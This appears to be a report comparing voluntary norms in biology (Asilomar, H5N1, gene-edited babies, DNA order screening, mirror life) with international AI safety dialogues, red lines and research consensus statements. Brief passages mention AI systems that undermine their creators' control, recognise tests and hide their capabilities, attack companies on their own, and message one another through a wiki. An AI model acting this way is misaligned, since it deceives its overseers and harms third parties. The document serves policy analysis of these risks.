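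Worried scientists wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for help. He met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and *Science* published their letter that July. They asked researchers everywhere to stop giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and to stop putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria, until the hazards had been discussed at an international meeting. They acknowledged that they had little data and that the pause might delay worthwhile research.

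Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody could punish a breach. But few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many of them needed a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) from Cohen, who asked recipients to promise not to use it for the most worrying experiments.

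### Matching containment to hazard

About 150 scientists from several countries met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with some lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published that June. A researcher would proceed as follows:

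1. Estimate the hazard as minimal, low, moderate or high, given where the DNA comes from and which organism will receive it.
2. Choose a laboratory to match. Good ordinary practice was enough for minimal hazards, while high ones required airlocks and filtered air.
3. Add biological barriers, meaning bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that cannot move into other bacteria.
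4. Defer the experiment if no available containment is good enough, for example if it involves DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

Experiments that combined genes from two species of bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only minimal precautions. Berg's abandoned experiment would have needed a moderate-containment laboratory and weakened bacteria. Biological barriers such as weakened bacteria made agreement easier because they let scientists resume much of their work without building the most expensive laboratories. But the hazard levels were educated guesses, and the organisers expected to revise them.

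In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines. They defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. A laboratory cloning DNA from most mammals, for instance, needed the third physical level and bacteria with no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. Each institution had to set up a committee to review such work, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant. Britain and other European countries adopted comparable rules without a treaty.

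The guidelines soon came under commercial pressure. In early 1977, a UCSF team racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi cites this breach as evidence that the rules did not effectively regulate the race. That is fair, but the team also destroyed its clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which suggests that NIH still had some influence over it. NIH had no such influence over private companies like Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976.

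NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, because the feared harm had not appeared. The case shows that scientists will follow shared rules for years, but not whether those rules would have contained a dangerous organism.

### Who and what did Asilomar leave out?

Critics object that a small group of scientists decided a public matter among themselves. Berg seems largely to have chosen the participants himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed genetic engineering, sent a document, but none of its members attended. One member, Jonathan King, told an interviewer that a single left-wing participant among 150 people would have been "a set-up". *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a letter that Kenneth Quade, a citizen from Wisconsin, wrote to Berg just before the conference. Quade reminded him that scientists themselves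 had called for a public discussion of the ethics and politics of genetic engineering.

The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of them, told the opening session that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to address it. One working group wanted an international treaty to ban the military construction of altered microbes. The organisers left the proposal out of their statement, and the participants settled for a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had already begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA.

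Commercial interests were already involved, but they were not on the agenda. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew about it. The university argued that owning the patent would help it keep the technique safe.

Berg later replied that the agenda was already full, safety was the urgent question, and many of the feared applications were still remote. A narrow agenda probably did help the participants reach agreement in four days. Cobb suggests that even one more determined opponent of regulation, the immunologist Niels Jerne, might have undermined the agreement. The public also got a say afterwards. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel then let the experiments proceed with a few extra precautions.

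Governments already had a treaty on weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Its members confirmed in 1980 that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union violated it anyway, so a statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped a secret military programme. Berg's reply is weakest on commerce, because the patent gave some of the field's leading scientists and their universities a financial interest in how soon the research resumed.

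### A year without H5N1 transmission experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 rarely spreads between people, and scientists use ferrets because ferrets catch and transmit flu much as humans do. NIH had funded both teams. That December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details others would need to repeat the experiments.

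On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, promised to pause any experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals for 60 days. They wanted to give governments and international organisations time to discuss the work. The pause eventually lasted a year, and the signatories appear to have kept to it. When they ended it in January 2013, they told colleagues who worked in the United States or received US funding to wait until the US government had set its conditions.

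The journals had less effect. The board dropped its objection after the papers were revised, and both appeared in full in 2012. The Dutch government delayed Fouchier by making him obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*.

NIH and other American agencies later used their funding more forcefully to limit dangerous research. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In July 2026 it issued a new policy on high-risk biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the director of NIH considers some categories of research "too risky to pursue", including dangerous experiments that give pathogens new abilities.

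### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington. The organising committee declared that it would be "irresponsible" to use such editing to produce a child until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. The committee could not enforce this. Chinese ethical rules from 2003 barred researchers from implanting embryos used in research but set no criminal penalty.

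He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. He announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong. A third child was born in 2019. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had made them public.

The gene-editing materials were cheap and easy to buy, and Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money, so he didn't need a grant from a cautious agency. The only check he had to pass was the hospital ethics committee, and the investigators found that he had used a forged approval to get around it. Journals could refuse his paper, but by then the twins had been born.

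His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The norm did not prevent the births, but it shaped the response. Scientists around the world condemned him almost at once, and in 2021 China turned the norm into law by making it a specific crime to implant edited embryos, much as Finnemore and Sikkink's account of internalisation would predict.

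### How a company checks a DNA order

Biologists often order DNA online from companies that assemble it chemically. In 2002 a team in New York State reported that it had built live poliovirus from mail-order DNA and the virus's published sequence. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Some DNA makers already checked their orders, and seven of them formed a group that summer to work out common practices.

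Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the procedures that followed. A careful company now works roughly like this:

1. It verifies the customer's identity, checks the name against government lists of banned buyers, and looks for warning signs, such as an unusual method of payment or a project that does not fit the person's job.
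2. Its software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known genes. Different DNA sequences can code for the same protein, so the software also works out which proteins the order could produce and compares those.
3. If the closest match is a dangerous pathogen or toxin, an expert examines the order.
4. The company asks what the DNA is for and confirms that the customer has a legitimate use for it.
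5. It fills or refuses the order, keeps a record, and reports unresolved suspicions to the authorities.

Screening software can flag only what the company has set it to look for. Canadian scientists bought DNA to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox, without triggering an alarm, because horsepox was not on the list of regulated agents (Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*).

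### Why a careful company can lose business

Screening DNA orders requires software, which is cheap, and experts, who are expensive. As the price of DNA fell, the experts' wages took up a larger share of each sale. A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, and its customers lose nothing because the danger falls on the public. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that voluntary screening therefore favours companies that do not screen.

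In 2009 the industry almost settled on a cheaper check, when two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed comparing orders automatically with a fixed list, without human experts. Other companies were already doing more, and after criticism the two withdrew the plan within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to have experts review suspicious orders. The agreement limited undercutting among members, but outsiders could still undercut them. The consortium estimated in 2017 that it covered about 80% of the global commercial market.

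Technical standards made the expectations clearer. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization include basic requirements for screening, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*. Suppliers don't have to meet these standards, but buyers can ask whether they do.

American guidance issued in 2010 was also voluntary. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, suggested that the government could give suppliers a strong incentive to screen by requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from those that did. The government adopted this idea in a 2024 framework, due to take effect in April 2025, although suppliers only had to declare that they complied. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the framework, and in May he ordered a replacement, which left suppliers unsure what they would have to do.

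The replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. New benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against a whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

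Privately funded buyers can still use suppliers that do not screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other objections from American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could spread very short orders across several suppliers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The standards institute also has no guaranteed money for its new duties.

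A law could cover every supplier, and many companies want one because it would make their rivals bear the same cost. In June 2026, leading American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI scientists also called for mandatory screening in a statement they agreed on in London. Two bills were pending in Congress in November.

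No binding global standard exists. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening for all sellers in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has voluntary guidance. China has no national screening rule, but BGI and Tsingke, two of its largest suppliers, have joined the consortium.

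Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so American rules also give foreign suppliers a reason to screen. That reason is weaker for companies with few American customers. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

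### A warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. Their proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

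This mismatch is dangerous because immune systems rely on molecules that fit the shapes of ordinary microbes, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium or be able to break it down. Viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. A mirror bacterium might starve because most natural food would also have the wrong handedness, but the 38 scientists said that some nutrients have no handedness and that an engineer could give the bacterium ways to use others.

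"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a 2024 paper in *Science*, recommended that researchers not build mirror bacteria and that funders not pay for such work, unless new evidence showed it to be safe. The warning carried weight partly because some of the scientists who wrote it had worked towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up her project.

Nobody had built a mirror organism by July 2026, when Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, described near-unanimous opposition to creating one. Ireland also found that preventing it was difficult. Mirror molecules could make useful medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, and scientists disagree about which steps towards a whole cell they should stop at. A mirror version of the ribosome, which makes proteins in a cell, would help chemists produce such medicines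 but also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years. Researchers have therefore given up little by holding back so far, and their restraint does not show what they would do if success were close.

### Who controlled what researchers needed?

The five cases differ in how dependent researchers were on someone who could refuse them.

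| Case | What the work required | Who could refuse it | Main way around a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Grants, approved plasmids and bacteria | NIH and local committees | Private money |
| H5N1 | Grants, secure laboratories | NIH and host institutions | Another country's money |
| Heritable editing | Embryos, a fertility clinic | Hospital ethics committees | Forged approval |
| DNA screening | Synthetic DNA | Suppliers | A supplier that does not screen |
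| Mirror life | Years of expensive research | Funders and universities | A willing private funder |

Voluntary rules held best when researchers repeatedly needed something from a body that could refuse it. A scientist who defied NIH in 1977 risked losing future grants as well as the current one. By contrast, He Jiankui needed only one approval, and nobody checked whether it was genuine.

The pauses of 1974 and 2012 were also easy to keep because each lasted about a year or less, and breaking them would have been conspicuous because the fields were small and most people in them knew each other. Scientists and companies also wanted to avoid clumsier laws. The DNA makers, for example, disliked a 2004 American law against making smallpox because its definition was so broad that it arguably covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Such motives can produce an agreement without any gatekeeper,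 but they give little protection against someone with private money who does not care what colleagues think.

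## How do AI scientists from rival countries agree on norms?

Most frontier AI comes from private companies that pay for their own research, so no funder like the NIH can restrain them by withholding grants. AI scientists who want limits have had to start with persuasion. Their longest-running attempt is a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western researchers.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

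In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang brought colleagues from China, North America and Europe to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Russell's research centre, CHAI, released the joint statement and its 19 signatures in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI safety summit.

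The gathering became a series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the first meeting, founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. The forum started inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and is now an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

Philanthropists pay for most of this, as far as public records show. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two 2024 grants from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, $500,000 for the dialogues and $580,000 for the forum. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records another $1,167,513, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. None of these donors is a government or an AI company, although Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

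Each meeting also has local partners, listed here with its main subject.

| Meeting | Partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration, audits and shutdown |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and verifiable red lines |
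| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

### How a statement comes about

A typical meeting lasts two to four days. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day comparing research plans and possible regulations, and agreed on a statement by the end of it. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but that is the organisers' own account. In Venice, policymakers joined on the second day, along with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed the meeting's statement. In Shanghai, the scientists again met officials and executives afterwards, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists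 from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The discussions among the scientists are therefore Track 2, and the sessions with officials come closer to Track 1.5.

The public sees the final text and the names, but not what anyone gave up to reach agreement. The best guide to the organisers' thinking is advice that Heide co-wrote in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). The paper recommends that participants treat such a meeting as a joint search for the truth, not a negotiation, and that nobody reveal afterwards who said what. It also suggests that facilitators split the group into smaller ones if it gets stuck, and use a shared glossary when English and Chinese terms do not match.

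They also warned that a meeting could backfire in two ways. Participants might pass on technical knowledge that helps a rival build more powerful AI. Officials might decide that the scientists were consorting with an adversary or making foreign policy without permission, which could damage the scientists' careers and influence.

Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans, as Soviet scientists did at the Pugwash conferences. A Chinese scientist's signature may therefore be weaker evidence of private conviction than an American's, but it is better evidence of what their government will tolerate.

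### What the five meetings agreed

At Oxford, the scientists asked governments to register all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They wanted developers to be forced to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it, but did not yet say where the red lines should be. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

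Five months later in Beijing they filled the gap. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
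- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that countries should lose access to global markets if an international audit found their AI rules too weak.

In Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement and made three recommendations, which Gardels printed in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The first was an international body where national safety authorities could coordinate and prepare for emergencies. The second was a graded system of checks. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is unlikely to cause harm. The third was a set of funds for research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and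 governments claim. The phrase "global public good", which had already appeared in the Oxford statement, means that everyone benefits from safer AI, including those who did not pay for it. Such goods usually attract too little money, which is an argument for joint funding.

The Shanghai meeting mostly repeated earlier requests, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive was among the signatories. The main change was in the evidence. Earlier statements had treated the gravest risks as mostly in the future, but the scientists now wrote that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for red lines on AI behaviour that others could verify, and for research into systems that are safe by design.

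In London, the scientists turned from AI that escapes human control to people who misuse AI. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published their statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They predicted that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very few resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. The prediction is unusually specific for such a statement, and anyone can check it in April 2027. The scientists asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted these thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

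The London statement does not use the term "red line". Rivals can probably agree more easily on misuse by criminals and terrorists, since neither the US nor the Chinese government wants either group to get weapons by misusing AI. The scientists asked each leading country to develop its own ability to test AI systems, so neither side would have to let the other inspect its models.

### What would it take to check a red line?

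The Beijing line on cyberattacks sounds clear until someone has to apply it. An inspector would first need several definitions.

Whether a model is "able" to attack depends on whether removable refusals count. A model may refuse to attack anyone in normal use but comply once somebody removes its safeguards, as OpenAI partly did before the Hugging Face attack. If removable refusals do not count, an open-weight model with the skills to attack crosses the line as soon as its developer releases it.

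OpenAI's agents picked their victim by themselves, but in another case a person might choose the target and leave everything else to the model. The inspector needs to know how much a person can help before the model no longer counts as acting autonomously.

Companies pay security experts to break into their systems with permission. A model that can do this useful work can also carry out cyberattacks.

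To apply the phrase *serious financial loss or similar harm*, somebody has to name a sum and decide whose losses count. The scientists gave no rule for deciding whether other harms, such as stolen credentials, are similar enough.

The inspector then has to measure the ability without harming anyone:

1. Build a realistic copy of, say, a bank's network, and estimate what a break-in there would cost.
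2. Give the model the tools, time and computing power that a serious attacker would have. A model with poor tools looks safer than it is.
3. Run the attack many times and count the successes.
4. Compare the result with a limit agreed in advance.

Even a perfect score leaves doubt. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%, so by the usual 95% standard the model could still succeed once in every seven or eight attempts. A much weaker model can also be dangerous to a patient attacker's victims. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give

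1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

as the chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that some models have begun to recognise tests, which makes their results harder to trust. A red line on behaviour, like those proposed in Shanghai, avoids part of this problem because outsiders can sometimes observe what a system has done, though perhaps only after the damage has occurred.

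Finally, both sides must accept whoever checks the models. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that scientists can work out which capabilities to test, what evidence to demand, and how outsiders could check a model without seeing its trained parameters or trade secrets. Dong also considers it naive to expect verification to remove politics, since people can still disagree about where to set the limits and whose test data to use.

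Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to turn red lines into tests. In July 2025 it published a framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines and earlier warning levels in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. Researchers then tested 18 leading models and found that none had crossed a red line. This shows that a laboratory can set red lines and test models against them, but the thresholds were its own, and no foreign government or developer has to accept them.

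In Beijing, the scientists wanted such definitions and tests ready before any system approached a line. Two years later in London, they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. By then, at least some systems had arguably crossed the cyberattack line, but there was no agreed test to determine whether they had.

### Singapore: agreeing on what to study

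Scientists have agreed much more easily on research priorities. In April 2025 Singapore's government hosted a conference that led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). More than 100 experts from 11 countries took part, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. A second conference in May 2026 produced an update with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes.

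Researchers led the writing. They compiled a draft from recent scientific work, including the International AI Safety Report, a joint assessment that Bengio chairs. They sent it to a 14-person steering committee and everyone attending the conference, revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments, and kept the points most people agreed on. Contributors took part as individuals, so OpenAI and Huawei did not themselves endorse anything. A Singaporean government agency helped run the secretariat and had a seat on the committee, which gave a government a larger role than in IDAIS.

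Casper and Mindermann give an economic reason why competitors can agree on norms. Some safety research gives nobody much competitive advantage, while an accident or attack anywhere can hurt the whole industry. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information.

It is also easy to agree that a subject deserves study. A company can call for better tests of biological risk and still release its next model on schedule, whereas a red line might force it to stop. A list of priorities can also grow to include everyone's main concern. The Singapore process left out policy research, and it turned the hardest dispute into another research task by listing clear and usable red lines as a problem for scientists to work on.

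The drawback is that nobody has to do anything differently, and more research alone would not change that. Casper and Mindermann themselves write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

### Preparing for failure

The 2025 priorities covered assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. In 2026 the contributors added societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI misuse and accidents. Work on resilience includes tracking AI agents and harmful models in circulation, reporting incidents, repairing software flaws faster, and screening DNA orders.

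They added resilience because prevention was visibly failing. Casper and Mindermann describe sharp rises in AI-enabled cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, and estimate that open-weight models are only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard in one company's model therefore helps for only a limited time before someone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Resilience is also an easy subject for rivals to discuss, because a country can protect its hospitals without restricting its own developers.

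The 2026 edition's companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles. These are closer to norms than the research list is, because they concern how companies should build and run agents.

| Stage | Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | An agent can reach only the files and tools its task requires |
| | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted and who is responsible for it |
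| | Auditability | The agent's actions leave a record that people can inspect |
| Testing and release | Validated deployment | Developers show that the agent works as intended before wider use |
| | Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attempts to hijack it |
| | Multi-agent stability | Agents working together do not set off harmful chain reactions |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Safety checks continue while the agent works |
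| | Interruptibility | People can stop the agent safely |
| | Legibility | People can understand what the agent is doing |
| | Human oversight | People remain in charge of important decisions |

Several of these are familiar from ordinary computer security, and companies already have tools for some. Researchers know least about groups of agents. This gap matters because OpenAI's agents allegedly used the German wiki to send one another messages.

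### A petition to the United Nations

In an IDAIS meeting, a few dozen people argue about a text until they can all sign it. For the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers wrote a short text first and then collected signatures. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026.

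More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The signatories include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and Z.ai, the company whose model Hugging Face used in its defence.

The organisers avoided endorsing any particular red line in order to gather so many names. They offer examples, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and warn that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's view. They also overstate one precedent by claiming on their page that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. The United States had not adopted it by 2024.

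After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They report that the same six dangers came up independently each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the workshops were not fully independent, since the same campaign convened them all. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), on a meeting of 76 experts in London, also lists human rights and AI control of critical infrastructure. It describes its specific red lines as having notable support but not full consensus.

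The petition shows that many influential people want limits, but smaller groups of scientists and diplomats still have to define them. In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement.

### Who was in the room?

Attendance at IDAIS is by invitation, and Guest and colleagues advised organisers to pick people who would engage constructively, for instance because they wanted to improve AI safety. Selecting people this way makes agreement more likely, but it also makes the result weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. In Shanghai, four of the 32 signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum or sat on its board.

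The three efforts also overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. All four founders of IDAIS served on the Singapore steering committee and signed the Global Call. Tallinn has given money to both organisations behind the Global Call and to the Oxford group that co-hosted the London meeting.

The organisers can reply that they want to find out whether well-connected people from rival countries can accept the same sentences, not to run an opinion poll, so the choice of people is less of a problem. One such person is Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The organisers' reply is a good one as long as nobody presents the statements as the view of the whole field.

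The absence of poorer countries is harder to defend. None of the affiliations listed for the first four IDAIS statements is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Chatham House hoped in 2024 that exchanges between scientists would make global talks more inclusive, and pointed to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which had contributors from 30 countries. The Singapore Consensus has contributors from only 13 countries, though an official from India's IT ministry contributed in 2026. The Global Call is more inclusive, with former presidents of Colombia and Peru and groups from Nigeria, Nepal and Bangladesh.

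Red lines arguably need the United States and China first, because they have most of the frontier developers. Norms on resilience should involve people from regions with weak defences against disease from the start, because they know best what they lack. The London scientists themselves called for particular attention to those regions.

### Vague words and missing authority

Futurism complained that the scientists in Venice explained at length what governments should do but were vague about the risks. Much of the Beijing text is also vague, relying on words like "unduly" and "substantially". Vague wording can still be a reasonable start. The 1979 air pollution convention was vague too, and sulphur limits still followed, but EMEP was measuring the pollution in the meantime. The AI red lines do not yet have a measurement programme that rival countries accept, so more precise wording may not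 follow by itself.

Critics can also point out that most signatories have no power over what a laboratory builds. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, sees this as a strength. He argues that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to restrain companies. But not all the signatories are disinterested. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing red lines, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai.

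Company signatures help only a little to answer the complaint about authority, because people sign as individuals. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to make sure participants understood the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise, trust would suffer when an employer did the opposite of what its employee had signed. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the Global Call, but that did not prevent the July attack.

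The scientists may have more influence through governments. Zhang, who is not a neutral source because he is a founder of the IDAIS series, says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies.

### Scientists who reject the premise

Some prominent researchers think the emphasis on extreme risk is wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed fears of an AI takeover. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracts from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected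 AI to change society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They preferred resilience to restrictions on who may build advanced models.

This objection is the most damaging one if Haas is right that experts gain influence by agreeing. A meeting that invites only worried scientists cannot resolve the disagreement.

Part of the objection is weaker now because AI agents have since attacked real companies without being told to. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, although no incident has come close to threatening humanity. The scientists have also moved closer to some of their critics' views. The Singapore priorities now cover sexual abuse images and the effects of chatbots on mental health, and the resilience pillar resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The London statement may be the easiest for sceptics to support, because someone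 who doubts that AI will ever escape human control can still want to protect hospitals from cyberattacks.

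## Who produces a shared scientific assessment of AI risk?

Worried and sceptical scientists can still write a scientific assessment together, setting out what the evidence shows and where they disagree. Kapoor helped write the best-known one on AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan is one of its senior advisers, although both are sceptical about extreme risks. People who design assessments for AI usually start from the example of climate change.

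### From Villach to the IPCC

Two UN agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions brought climate scientists together in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. In 1980 the scientists thought it was too early to plan controls on carbon dioxide. By the 1985 meeting, scientists from 29 countries concluded that greenhouse gases could cause more warming in the first half of the 21st century than humans had ever experienced, and they urged governments to start considering policies.

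In 1986 the sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. It had seven members and little money, but it didn't need any government's approval for what it wrote. One of its working groups later proposed 2°C of warming as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly. Governments had not chosen these experts and had no reason to feel bound by their conclusions. Shardul Agrawala found in a 1998 article that American officials in particular wanted a body in which governments took part. In 1988 the two UN agencies created one, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the advisory group gradually became inactive.

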